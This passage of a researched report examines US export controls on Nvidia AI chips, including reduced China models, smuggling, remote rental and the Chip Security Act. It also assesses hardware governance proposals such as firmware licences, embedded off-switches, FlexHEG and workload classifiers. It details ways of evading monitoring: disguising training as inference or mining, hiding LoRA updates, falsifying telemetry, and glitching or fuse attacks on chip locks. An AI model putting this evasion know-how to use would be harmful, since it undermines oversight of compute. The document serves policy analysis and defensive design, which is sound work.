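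NVLink on both generations consists of separate links of 50 GB per second, so Nvidia apparently left eight working, out of 12 on the A100 and 18 on the H100. It has not explained how it disabled the rest.

In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection threshold, which brought both chips under the controls. The new rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), by the number of bits in each number it works on:

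score = TOPS × bits

The controls cover chips that score 4,800 or more, and some slower chips that meet lower thresholds. The H100 reaches 1,979 TOPS on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, reaches 296 TOPS and scores 2,368, just under one of those lower thresholds, 2,400.

| Chip for China | Released | Full version | What Nvidia reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 | A100 | Connection between chips, from 600 to 400 GB per second |
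| H800 | 2023 | H100 | Connection between chips, from 900 to 400 GB per second |
| H20 | 2024 | H100 | 8-bit speed, from 1,979 to 296 TOPS |
| RTX 5090D | January 2025 | RTX 5090 | Rated AI performance, from 3,352 to 2,375 TOPS |
| RTX 5090 D v2 | August 2025 | RTX 5090 | The same, plus memory, from 32 to 24 GB |

The H20 had only 15% of the H100's computing speed, but it had more memory, which was also about a fifth faster. It could therefore keep up with an H100 at generating a language model's answers, which depends mostly on memory speed. The cap on computing speed mainly slowed training and the reading of long prompts. It became somewhat less effective, without anyone having to modify the chip, as companies used more of their computing for running models.

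US policy on these chips also changed repeatedly. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and let sales resume that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a faster relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. ABC News reports that a January 2026 rule put such sales under case-by-case review. A Chinese firm that could not buy a chip therefore had some reason to wait for the rules to change.

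### How DeepSeek and Tencent worked within the limits

The best public account of working with a reduced chip is the technical report that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it sends each token to a few of its many "experts", sections of the network spread across different chips. This reduces computation but requires the chips to exchange data constantly, and Nvidia had slowed that exchange in the H800.

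DeepSeek found that without countermeasures the chips would spend about as long exchanging data as calculating. Its engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic between servers. They scheduled the work so that data for one batch moved while the chips calculated another. They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 computing units for transfers and wrote part of the transfer code in a language close to the chip's own instructions. They also avoided splitting single layers across chips during training, the arrangement that depends most on fast links.

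DeepSeek's whole training run took 2.79 million chip hours, or 57 days with every chip running. The company put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments.

DeepSeek's engineers did all this without altering the H800, much as owners of the CMP 170HX rewrote programs to avoid the slow instruction, although DeepSeek's engineers had far more to rewrite. Their task was also easier than that of the miners who adapted their work to escape Nvidia's limiter, because the H800 had no detector to evade. The owner of a chip with a fixed cap can experiment openly and even publish the results.

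Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said in 2024 that a new version of its data-centre network had made communication between chips 60% more efficient and the training of large models 20% faster. In May 2025 its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips in stock to train several more generations of models. He expected better software to get more work out of each chip.

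These are companies' accounts of their own success, and both companies had reason to reassure customers or investors. Software had reduced the effects of the restriction but had not eliminated them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's real problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

### The RTX 5090D and the three-second lock

The RTX 5090D, a gaming card for the Chinese market, is the export product most often said to contain a lock like the mining limiter. Around its launch in January 2025, posts on Chinese hardware forums claimed that the card would recognise AI work and lock itself after three seconds. Western hardware sites repeated the claim. If it were true, the lock would be the first workload detector Nvidia had aimed at AI.

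Nvidia confirmed a lower AI rating for the 5090D, which it lists at 2,375 TOPS, 29% below the 3,352 of the ordinary RTX 5090. The two cards have the same number of general-purpose cores and the same 32 GB of memory.

The export rules are enough to explain the 5090D's rating of 2,375, because a fixed cap at that level complies with them without any detector. Nvidia's rating counts operations on 4-bit numbers and doubles the total on the assumption that the chip can skip half of them. The export score leaves out that doubling and multiplies the result by the bit length. The ordinary card therefore scores 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704, above the threshold of 4,800, and the 5090D scores 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750.

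No published test appears to have confirmed the three-second lock on a card bought in a shop, and nobody has announced a way to remove it. There may never have been a lock, so the lack of an announced bypass is not evidence that a firmware lock withstood attempts to break it. The card's lower AI speed is a separate limit. The core counts match, so something in the chip or its firmware must slow the AI calculations, but Nvidia has not said what. Removing that limit would make the card up to 41% faster at AI, which gives people much less reason to try than they have with the 32-fold throttle on the CMP 170HX.

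### Smuggled chips

Many buyers got unrestricted chips instead. About 140,000 AI chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion reached China illegally in 2024, according to an estimate quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund. A 2025 CNAS study gives the same central estimate, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. This uncertainty is unlikely to shrink much because smugglers do not report their sales.

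Nvidia long denied that chip smuggling was a problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its latest systems weighs nearly two tons, as Fortune reported. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

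Criminal cases give a firmer minimum for the scale of smuggling. A contractor tied to the server maker Super Micro has pleaded guilty in a case involving $2.5 billion of servers diverted to China (Holloway, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case*, 2026). On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on a charge, not yet proved, of smuggling more than $300 million of servers (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026).

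These cases involve ordinary smuggling methods. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that looked legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia, relabelled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. None of this requires an engineer who understands firmware, and a smuggled H100 has no performance cap to work around.

Some of the trade passes through firms in the United States, so an export check on the first sale would show an American buyer. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the US had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and that some had then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

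### Chips rented abroad

A company can also leave the chips in another country and use them over the internet. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Tencent had gained access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Osaka through a Japanese company, Datasection. At the Senate Banking Committee's December 2026 hearing, its chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

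Export controls mainly govern where goods go, so renting chips abroad was often lawful. Renting also defeats a location check without any tampering. A chip in Malaysia would correctly report that it was in Malaysia, whoever was training a model on it. Stopping this requires checking the data centre's customers or limiting what they can do with the chip.

The US Commerce Department tightened the rules in November 2026. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. EconoTimes notes an exception for businesses headquartered in the United States. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, complained that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of checks (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence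 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

No estimate of rented computing is as widely used as the one for smuggling. Renting has drawbacks for a state, since the data center's owner or the host government can end the contract, and a military user is unlikely to want its data in a foreign data center. A commercial developer may find those risks acceptable, at least compared with the cost of attacking a chip.

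### China's suspicion of hidden controls

Beijing has treated restrictions inside chips as a reason not to buy them. At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, questioned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its chips. According to Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed location tracking and a way to shut the chips down remotely. It demanded documents about the alleged back door in the H20. Nvidia denied that one existed, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

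The accusation probably grew out of the American debate. Earlier in 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed. Foster was planning a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A foreign regulator could easily conclude that the controls were already in place and only needed to be activated, though a maker that can verify a chip's identity is still far from being able to turn the chip off.

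China's purchases have shrunk since then, partly by choice. In May 2026 it refused to import the RTX 5090 D v2, a card Nvidia had cut down to satisfy American rules. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

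Chinese suppliers have filled part of the gap by using more chips and more power. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which joins 384 of the company's Ascend chips, with Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. Each Huawei chip was less than a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, but the whole system was about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's and used nearly four times the electricity. Replacing Nvidia's chips has been harder in training. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's.

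It is hard to say how much the fear of hidden controls reduced sales. China had wanted its own chip industry for years, and a security scare is a convenient way to push reluctant companies towards domestic products. Either way, suspicion of a kill switch discouraged sales even though none had been built. A real one would presumably discourage them more, and a restriction built into chips has no effect on a country that has stopped buying them.

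### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software

The Chip Security Act had not become law by 4 December 2026, but it was close. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he had not signalled support before. Faisal reports that the text of the defence bill was due within days. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address remote access from overseas data centres.

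The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year and a choice of methods, including location signals and site visits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls these visits "periodic", which does not mean unannounced. An owner warned of a visit could move chips in or out before the inspectors arrived. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is practical, and smugglers have already staged a Malaysian data centre for inspectors.

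The location signals rely on the limited speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's answer reaches a server within one millisecond of the server's request, the chip can be no more than 100 km away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A server in Kuala Lumpur, some 2,500 km from Shenzhen, would receive an answer from a chip there after at least 25 milliseconds. An owner who had stolen the chip's signing key could still cheat by answering from a computer near the server.

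The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that such requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia has called the software technically feasible. The objection is hard to sustain because Nvidia now plans to require a version of the software.

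Nvidia's free tool, Fleet Intelligence, dates from 2025 and monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, Martin reports. Smugglers may have moved more chips than that in 2024 alone. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites. It has not said when it will start requiring the tool, which can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China.

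The tool will probably work best on firms that expect to buy from Nvidia again, because they risk losing future supply if their chips stop reporting, much as a console owner risks losing online play. It will probably work less well on a shell company that plans to sell its chips and disappear, since that company doesn't need future supply.

### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia argued against built-in kill switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in the summer of 2025, soon after the Chinese accusation. It argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and that customers would stop trusting American technology. Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and many other systems, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could do great damage. The company compared building in a switch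 to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

Chips that someone else can turn off pose a real danger, as Nvidia argues, because any remote shutdown needs an authorising secret that could be stolen. Lapsus$ had stolen internal data from Nvidia three years earlier. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to a fixed cap, which gives an outsider nothing to trigger, and Nvidia has sold many products with caps it chose itself.

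Nvidia warns against back doors by citing the flaws that researchers found in the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that kept a copy of each key available to the government. The flaws are also a precedent for users circumventing a restriction built into a chip. In 1994, before many people had bought the chip, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the government out. The chip used a code of only 16 bits to check the field that gave the government access, so a user could try up to 65,536 false fields until the chip accepted one.

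Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill doesn't contain what Nvidia is attacking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Location software would not reveal what a chip was computing and could not slow it. A chip moved to a forbidden country would keep working as before. Data centres with no outside connection could use audits or certificates from a US company instead.

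Nvidia and the bill's supporters are therefore closer on location software than their slogans suggest. Nvidia has said it accepts optional software that the customer controls, and the bill's supporters quote that statement back to the company. Both sides rely on the cooperation of the chip's owner, who in a smuggling case has something to hide. The owner can remove software they control, and the bill would then depend on someone noticing that the chip had stopped reporting and finding it.

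The bill also no longer includes the part of Foster's plan most like the locks on consoles and graphics cards, a requirement that chips not start without a licence. If it passes, it will test whether chips can report accurately on their owners, but not whether a lock can stop an owner from using them.

### Whether cracking was hard or only unnecessary

In four years of controls, Chinese firms bought chips with reduced performance, wrote better software for them, smuggled in full-performance ones, rented others abroad and began replacing them with domestic ones. No public report describes a firm or a state unlocking a reduced export chip. Nvidia's limits may have been too hard to remove, or nobody may have needed to try.

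For the A800 and H800, lack of need is the better explanation. DeepSeek used about 15% of each H800's computing units to manage communication. A faster connection would surely have freed only some of these units, and even freeing all of them would have given the model itself at most 18% more. A company could reasonably prefer to have its engineers work on software, which would also be useful on its next chips.

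The protection on the A800 may not have been strong either. The A800 uses the same chip as the CMP 170HX, on which Kate restored NVLink by attacking the fuses. The same attack might restore the missing links on an A800, though nobody has reported trying it.

The H20 is a better test because unlocking it would have been far more valuable. It has 78 active computing units, while the H100 has 132. That difference accounts for a 1.7-fold loss of speed, but the total loss is 6.7-fold, so Nvidia seems to have also slowed AI calculations in each unit about fourfold. Removing only that throttle would have given an owner more than half the speed of an H100, and Chinese companies owned hundreds of thousands of H20s.

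Prices in 2024 suggest that the market knew of no cheap way to turn an H20 into something close to an H100. Resellers in China were asking roughly $12,000 to $15,000 for an H20, while the smuggling estimate of $5 billion to $7 billion for 140,000 chips implies $36,000 to $50,000 each. If a workshop could have converted an H20 for a few thousand dollars, few buyers would have paid three times as much for a smuggled chip and risked losing the shipment. Firms therefore probably failed to defeat the H20's limits for at least a year despite a strong motive, although Nvidia may have built some of those limits into the circuit, where no firmware attack could reach them.

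This evidence is less informative about states. A national laboratory that had found a method might use it on only a few thousand military or intelligence chips, too few to affect prices, and would have strong reason to keep it secret. The public record contains a regulator's questions and a customs refusal, but nothing about what such laboratories have attempted.

The controls have also left open easier routes than attacking firmware, such as smuggling chips or renting them, and the US government is now trying to close these routes. Location checks would make smuggling riskier, and the new licence rules and the AI Overwatch Act would make renting harder. As those routes become more difficult, attacking the chip becomes more attractive by comparison, unless domestic chips improve quickly enough to make an attack unnecessary. If a lock were introduced alongside these measures, chip owners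 would have fewer alternatives than DeepSeek had in 2024.

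## Proposed AI restrictions tested against the recorded failures

If smuggling chips and renting them abroad both become harder, more will depend on the strength of the lock itself. Earlier locks failed in four main ways. Some makers released the wrong software or lost a secret, as Nvidia did with its 470.05 driver and Sony did with its signing keys. Some owners changed their programs to get around the lock, as Ethereum miners did. Pry found a flaw in the CMP 170HX's signed security code, and Gaasedelen attacked the Xbox One's hardware directly. The main proposals for AI chips differ widely in how well they resist these failures.

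### How the designs work

The simplest proposal is an operating licence that a chipmaker could add to existing chips through a firmware update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes firmware that checks each licence and counts clock cycles against it. The paper's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in about 7.7 days and then stop until it received another licence.

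To record which licences it has already accepted, the chip needs memory that its owner cannot rewrite. One-time fuses would work, but Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare, so each licence would have to last longer. A chip without such memory could send the regulator a random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply.

Petrie's later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, builds the check into the circuit thousands of times over. Each "security block" controls some small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works in five steps:

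1. It starts with an allowance of zero whenever the power comes on.
2. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into the circuit, then increases its allowance.
5. It subtracts one for every operation it handles, and stops working at zero.

A block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100's 80 billion transistors.

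Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) leave the decision to a separate small computer, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls a guarantee processor. It monitors the AI chip and checks whether the work follows agreed rules, while a sealed enclosure protects both from tampering. In one version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so it can block work as well as observe it. A modified network card could do this for existing chips. The parties to an agreement could change the rules later if enough of them approved.

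Workload classifiers use signals such as power draw to estimate whether a chip is training a model. They do not slow the chip themselves, so someone has to act on the result.

The throttling design that Ma, Forzani and colleagues published at Princeton in July 2026 slows a chip once something else has decided that it should slow down. Shrinking the chip's shared cache mainly slows the reading of prompts. In simulation, making the same cache respond eight times more slowly cut the speed of writing answers by 80% and of reading prompts by only 3%, so slowing both would take two controls. The slowest control to take effect needed about 80,000 clock cycles, which is 57 microseconds on an A100 (the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds is a slip). Six programs unrelated to language models mostly kept much more of their speed. The simulations covered inference, the running of finished models, but not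 training.

An owner who wanted full speed could block a command to slow the chip down. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes chips that stop when their permission runs out, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. The Princeton throttle would need a similar rule to restrain an unwilling owner.

The table gives a rough assessment of each design. Much of it is judgement, since most of the designs exist only on paper.

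| Design | Vendor error or leak | Reshaped workload | Flawed security code | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | Exposed | Mostly safe | Exposed, and one flaw could free every chip | Weak |
| Embedded off-switches | Exposed if the issuer's key leaks | Safe if blocks guard every path | Hard to attack, impossible to patch | Strong in theory |
| FlexHEG | Better protected, since several parties approve updates | Depends on how well the rules are written | Small processor, but complex rules | Depends on the enclosure |
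| Workload classifier | A leak helps evaders | Main weakness | Exposed if the owner's software supplies the readings | Outside sensors need guarding |
| Princeton throttle | Depends on who controls the trigger | Untested | Depends on the trigger | Assumed impossible |

### Vendor errors and stolen keys

A firmware licence could fail just as Nvidia's first mining limiter did. Petrie points out that a chip accepts any genuine firmware newer than the minimum version it has recorded. If the maker released one faulty version, owners who had last updated before that release could install it and keep it indefinitely, as owners of early RTX 3060 cards could with driver 470.05.

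The scheme also depends on two private keys. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences, and anyone who stole the chipmaker's key could replace the firmware that checks them. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two thirds of an approved group. That protects the licences but not the chipmaker's key, and an employee of the chipmaker could still hide a back door in the firmware.

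Embedded off-switches would survive a firmware mistake because they do not run firmware. A leak of the issuer's private key would be more damaging, because the matching public key is part of the circuit and could not be replaced in chips already made. The proposal would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign. It must also guard against losing every copy of the keys, which would permanently disable the chips. Backups in several countries would prevent that, but they would also create more places from which the keys could be stolen.

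One version of FlexHEG's enclosure has a similar weak point. The enclosure's electrical properties would generate a secret key that the chip needs to decrypt its firmware, and opening the enclosure would destroy the key. But Petrie and Aarne note that attackers could use the decrypted firmware on all their chips after obtaining it once, and that a single dishonest employee could leak it.

A companion report, Aarne and Petrie (2025), *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considers sabotage at the factory. Inspectors could test one finished device in every thousand. If a saboteur had compromised 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. Shipping devices to customers at random would also make it harder for the saboteur to buy the compromised ones.

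### Disguised workloads

Disguising a program does not evade a licence that counts clock cycles, because every program uses them. Petrie therefore expected firmware licensing to be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to tell one kind of work from another. An owner might still find operations that escape the count, much as owners of the CMP 170HX found programs that avoided its slow instruction. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes auditing the chip's layout to ensure that every path passes through several blocks.

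Classifiers are much more vulnerable to disguise. Ansari reports 95% accuracy with cooperative users, but he noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported such a test two months later.

The researchers recorded nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Over five rounds, they alternated between disguising training and improving the classifier used to detect it. They ended with 20 families of disguise, which included slowing the chip's clock, adding idle time, mixing training with inference and imitating cryptocurrency mining.

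The classifier reached 98.2% accuracy across the whole collection. In a harder test, it had to recognise a family of disguises that had been left out of its training data. Its average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when the test included evaders who had studied the classifier. It recognised 15 of the 20 families at least 90% of the time, but on the hardest families its accuracy ranged from 87% down to 43%.

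False alarms would also be a problem in checks of many chips. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of permitted work, so one check of 10,000 chips doing only permitted work could produce about 300 alarms. A regulator could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more hidden training.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the monitor an advantage. Training runs a model forwards and then works backwards to find out how to improve it, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. A developer can't skip the backward pass, just as a miner couldn't skip Ethereum's memory reads, but the developer can spread it thinly among other work.

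The results also assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings, which normally pass through software the owner controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that software by clamping a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The sensor took 10 million measurements a second for five seconds at a time. A classifier used these measurements to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen before.

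Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, testing each on a classifier that had not seen it. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small add-on to the model, and hid the short updates among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught it between 48% and 88% of the time.

An extra rule, which checked for a brief dip in power when the model's parameters changed, raised that to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after studying this disguise, so the figure is a poor guide to how the rule would perform against a different one. An evader who knew about the rule would presumably try to fill the dip with other work.

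The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model. With the smallest loss, an evader would keep about as much speed as miners did with the first partial workaround for Nvidia's limiter. Miners found that workaround worth using, and a developer with no legal way to train might accept a much larger loss.

Measuring how much computation a chip has done is harder than recognising the type of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden work an inspector could rule out from electricity use alone. On an A100, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold across number formats, and twofold within one common format. An operator could therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the rest for hidden work.

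In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for its declared type of work. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster number format. This is an upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The upper limit fell to 0.059 of capacity under their tightest conditions, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work.

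Another approach is to give the chip timed tests. Monfared and colleagues proposed four kinds, including one that checks how much of the GPU's memory is free. The tests do not rely on the chip's own readings, but Kimpson and colleagues object that they still run on hardware the operator controls.

Ma and colleagues expect that rewriting software would recover little speed on a throttled chip, because the programs they simulated already adapt to the available hardware. They did not test programs written specifically for the throttled chip. DeepSeek's engineers got much more out of the restricted H800 than ordinary software would have, which is a reason to doubt that expectation. However, the H800's limitation was a slow connection between chips, and a smaller cache may leave less room for such improvements.

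### Errors in the security code

A firmware licence would rely on the same kind of protection that failed on the CMP 170HX, where Nvidia had signed a program containing a flaw. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 has the main features his design needs, including signature checks and protection against old firmware. But those features do not detect errors in genuine firmware, and a single error could let users bypass the restrictions on every chip running that firmware.

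Petrie wants reviewers who are independent of the chipmaker, because the chipmaker would have reason to keep the scheme cheap and avoid disrupting customers. Aarne and Petrie add that chipmakers rush to release new products and that buyers can't easily judge a chip's security. They expect a slower, open process with expert review to produce safer designs.

Embedded off-switches have no program for an attacker to overflow. But if the blocks shared an error in their circuit design, the chip would contain thousands of copies of it, and no update could remove them. To guard against this, the proposal would put several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use a different type of cryptography. Others would use none and would accept a licence only if it contained the right pieces of a long secret stored in advance. An error could also make blocks refuse valid licences, disabling the chips of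 customers who had followed the rules.

FlexHEG's guarantee processor could be small enough for outsiders to inspect, and its makers could publish the design without revealing the AI chip's secrets. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result. But the rules these processors enforce could be much more complicated than a licence check. Even if the processors worked perfectly, a developer might find a forbidden workload that satisfied the rule as written.

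### Thousands of locks or one sealed enclosure

Petrie conceded in 2024 that firmware licences would be vulnerable to physical attack, but thought such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Kate's attack on the CMP 170HX weakens the point about expense, since the parts cost $8, although that card uses an older chip. The point about repetition has held up better, because each card took hours of work and some attempts failed.

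Embedded off-switches are a proposed response to this weakness. They are meant to stop a secret project with $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and withstanding a state is a more ambitious test. To use a chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of its off-switch blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Gaasedelen's voltage drops on the Xbox One each worked about once in 100 tries. If 1,000 blocks failed independently at that rate, the chance of all failing together would be one in 10^2000. That figure overstates the protection, because the blocks share a power supply, so one disturbance could affect many of them, and an attacker might defeat them one after another while the power stayed on. The proposal would vary the timing of the checks from block to block and add detectors that reset the allowance after a disturbance.

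Ansari doubts that all this would fit into 40,000 transistors. He notes that smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to resist disturbances and to avoid leaking secrets through their power use. Leakage is hardly a concern for the main version of the block, because it stores only a public key, which isn't secret. Even at four times their planned size, 10,000 blocks would take up only about 2% of an H100's transistors.

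FlexHEG instead puts most of the defence in the enclosure. A fine mesh of conductors in the walls could detect a hole, and the device could then destroy the AI chip with a surge of voltage. A battery would keep the sensors working while the chip was unplugged. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard, and knew of no public break of any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne believe states could probably get into the best current enclosures, but can't estimate the cost per device.

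AI chips would be harder to enclose than those devices because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. They also need repairs. While training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced most of the unexpected ones to hardware faults. If nobody may open the enclosure, one faulty part could make several working chips unusable. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips.

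A new design also takes years to replace the chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to the leading chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would still matter at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, longer than most console locks lasted.

### Why small jobs are harder to restrict than large ones

How many chips an attacker has to free depends on what the restriction is meant to prevent. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The time for a job is then

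time = total operations / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

A small job might be fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a little more training. If the job needs 10^21 operations, eight chips take 10^21 / (8 × 4 × 10^14) = 312,500 seconds, or 3.6 days. A large training run might need 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

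| Job | Operations | Chips | Time at full speed | Time at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10^21 | 8 | 3.6 days | 7.2 days |
| Large training run | 10^25 | 10,000 | 29 days | 58 days |

Halving the chips' speed delays the small developer by less than four days. It delays the large one by a month, which might matter in a race between companies or states. Either could avoid the delay by doubling its number of chips. At $30,000 per chip, that would cost the small developer $240,000 and the large one $300 million.

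Freeing chips has the same imbalance. An owner who frees eight chips can fine-tune at full speed, even if the lock holds on every other chip. Those eight would need 99 years for the large run. If the owner of 10,000 half-speed chips freed 1,000 of them, the run would still take about 53 days, assuming the software could give the faster chips more of the work. If each chip took 24 hours of work to free, a workshop handling 50 at a time could free eight in a day but would need 200 days for all 10,000.

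Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion but don't calculate it. They write that a few compromised chips are enough to break rules on fine-tuning or on how people use a model, while breaking rules on developing new models takes many chips. Stealing a powerful model from a protected system might take only one compromised chip.

Even with monitoring, hidden work could use up to 5.9% of a data centre's capacity under Kimpson and colleagues' tightest limit. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, that is equivalent to 590 chips, far more than fine-tuning needs but too few to complete the large run within a year.

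Ansari notes that the computing power needed for a given level of performance also falls every year as methods improve. If it fell tenfold, a developer could repeat today's 29-day run with 1,000 freed chips. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same methods also help developers who have more chips, so a restriction could still hold back the most capable models of the day. That reply is reasonable for a policy meant to stay ahead of a rival, but not for one meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach permanently.

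Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards from the rules. They accept that this leaves small amounts of computing power available for fine-tuning and running models, and rely on developers to protect the most powerful models from theft. Preventing theft wouldn't help with a model whose developer had already published it.

### Tamper evidence and inspection

Ansari argues that designers should set a different standard for each kind of opponent instead of treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. Against firms and well-funded groups outside government, a restriction should make circumvention cost more than compliance. Against states, it should ensure that tampering leaves detectable traces. He thinks existing techniques can in principle deal with most attacks by firms.

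He rates workload classification as ready for cooperative users but in need of more engineering before it works against hostile ones. Off-switches and FlexHEG, in his view, still need research and development. He considers remote disabling technically plausible but politically speculative, because few governments would accept another country's power to turn off their chips. Physical inspection is the only verification tool on his list that he considers fully ready.

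Petrie and Aarne argue that the kind of enclosure a chip needs depends on its purpose. If an inspector wants to know what a chip did last month, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering may be enough. If the owner is promising how the chip will be used next month, the enclosure would have to disable the chip as soon as someone tampers with it, because the owner could otherwise open it, break the promise and accept the consequences. Enclosures that only show tampering are easier to build, since they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism.

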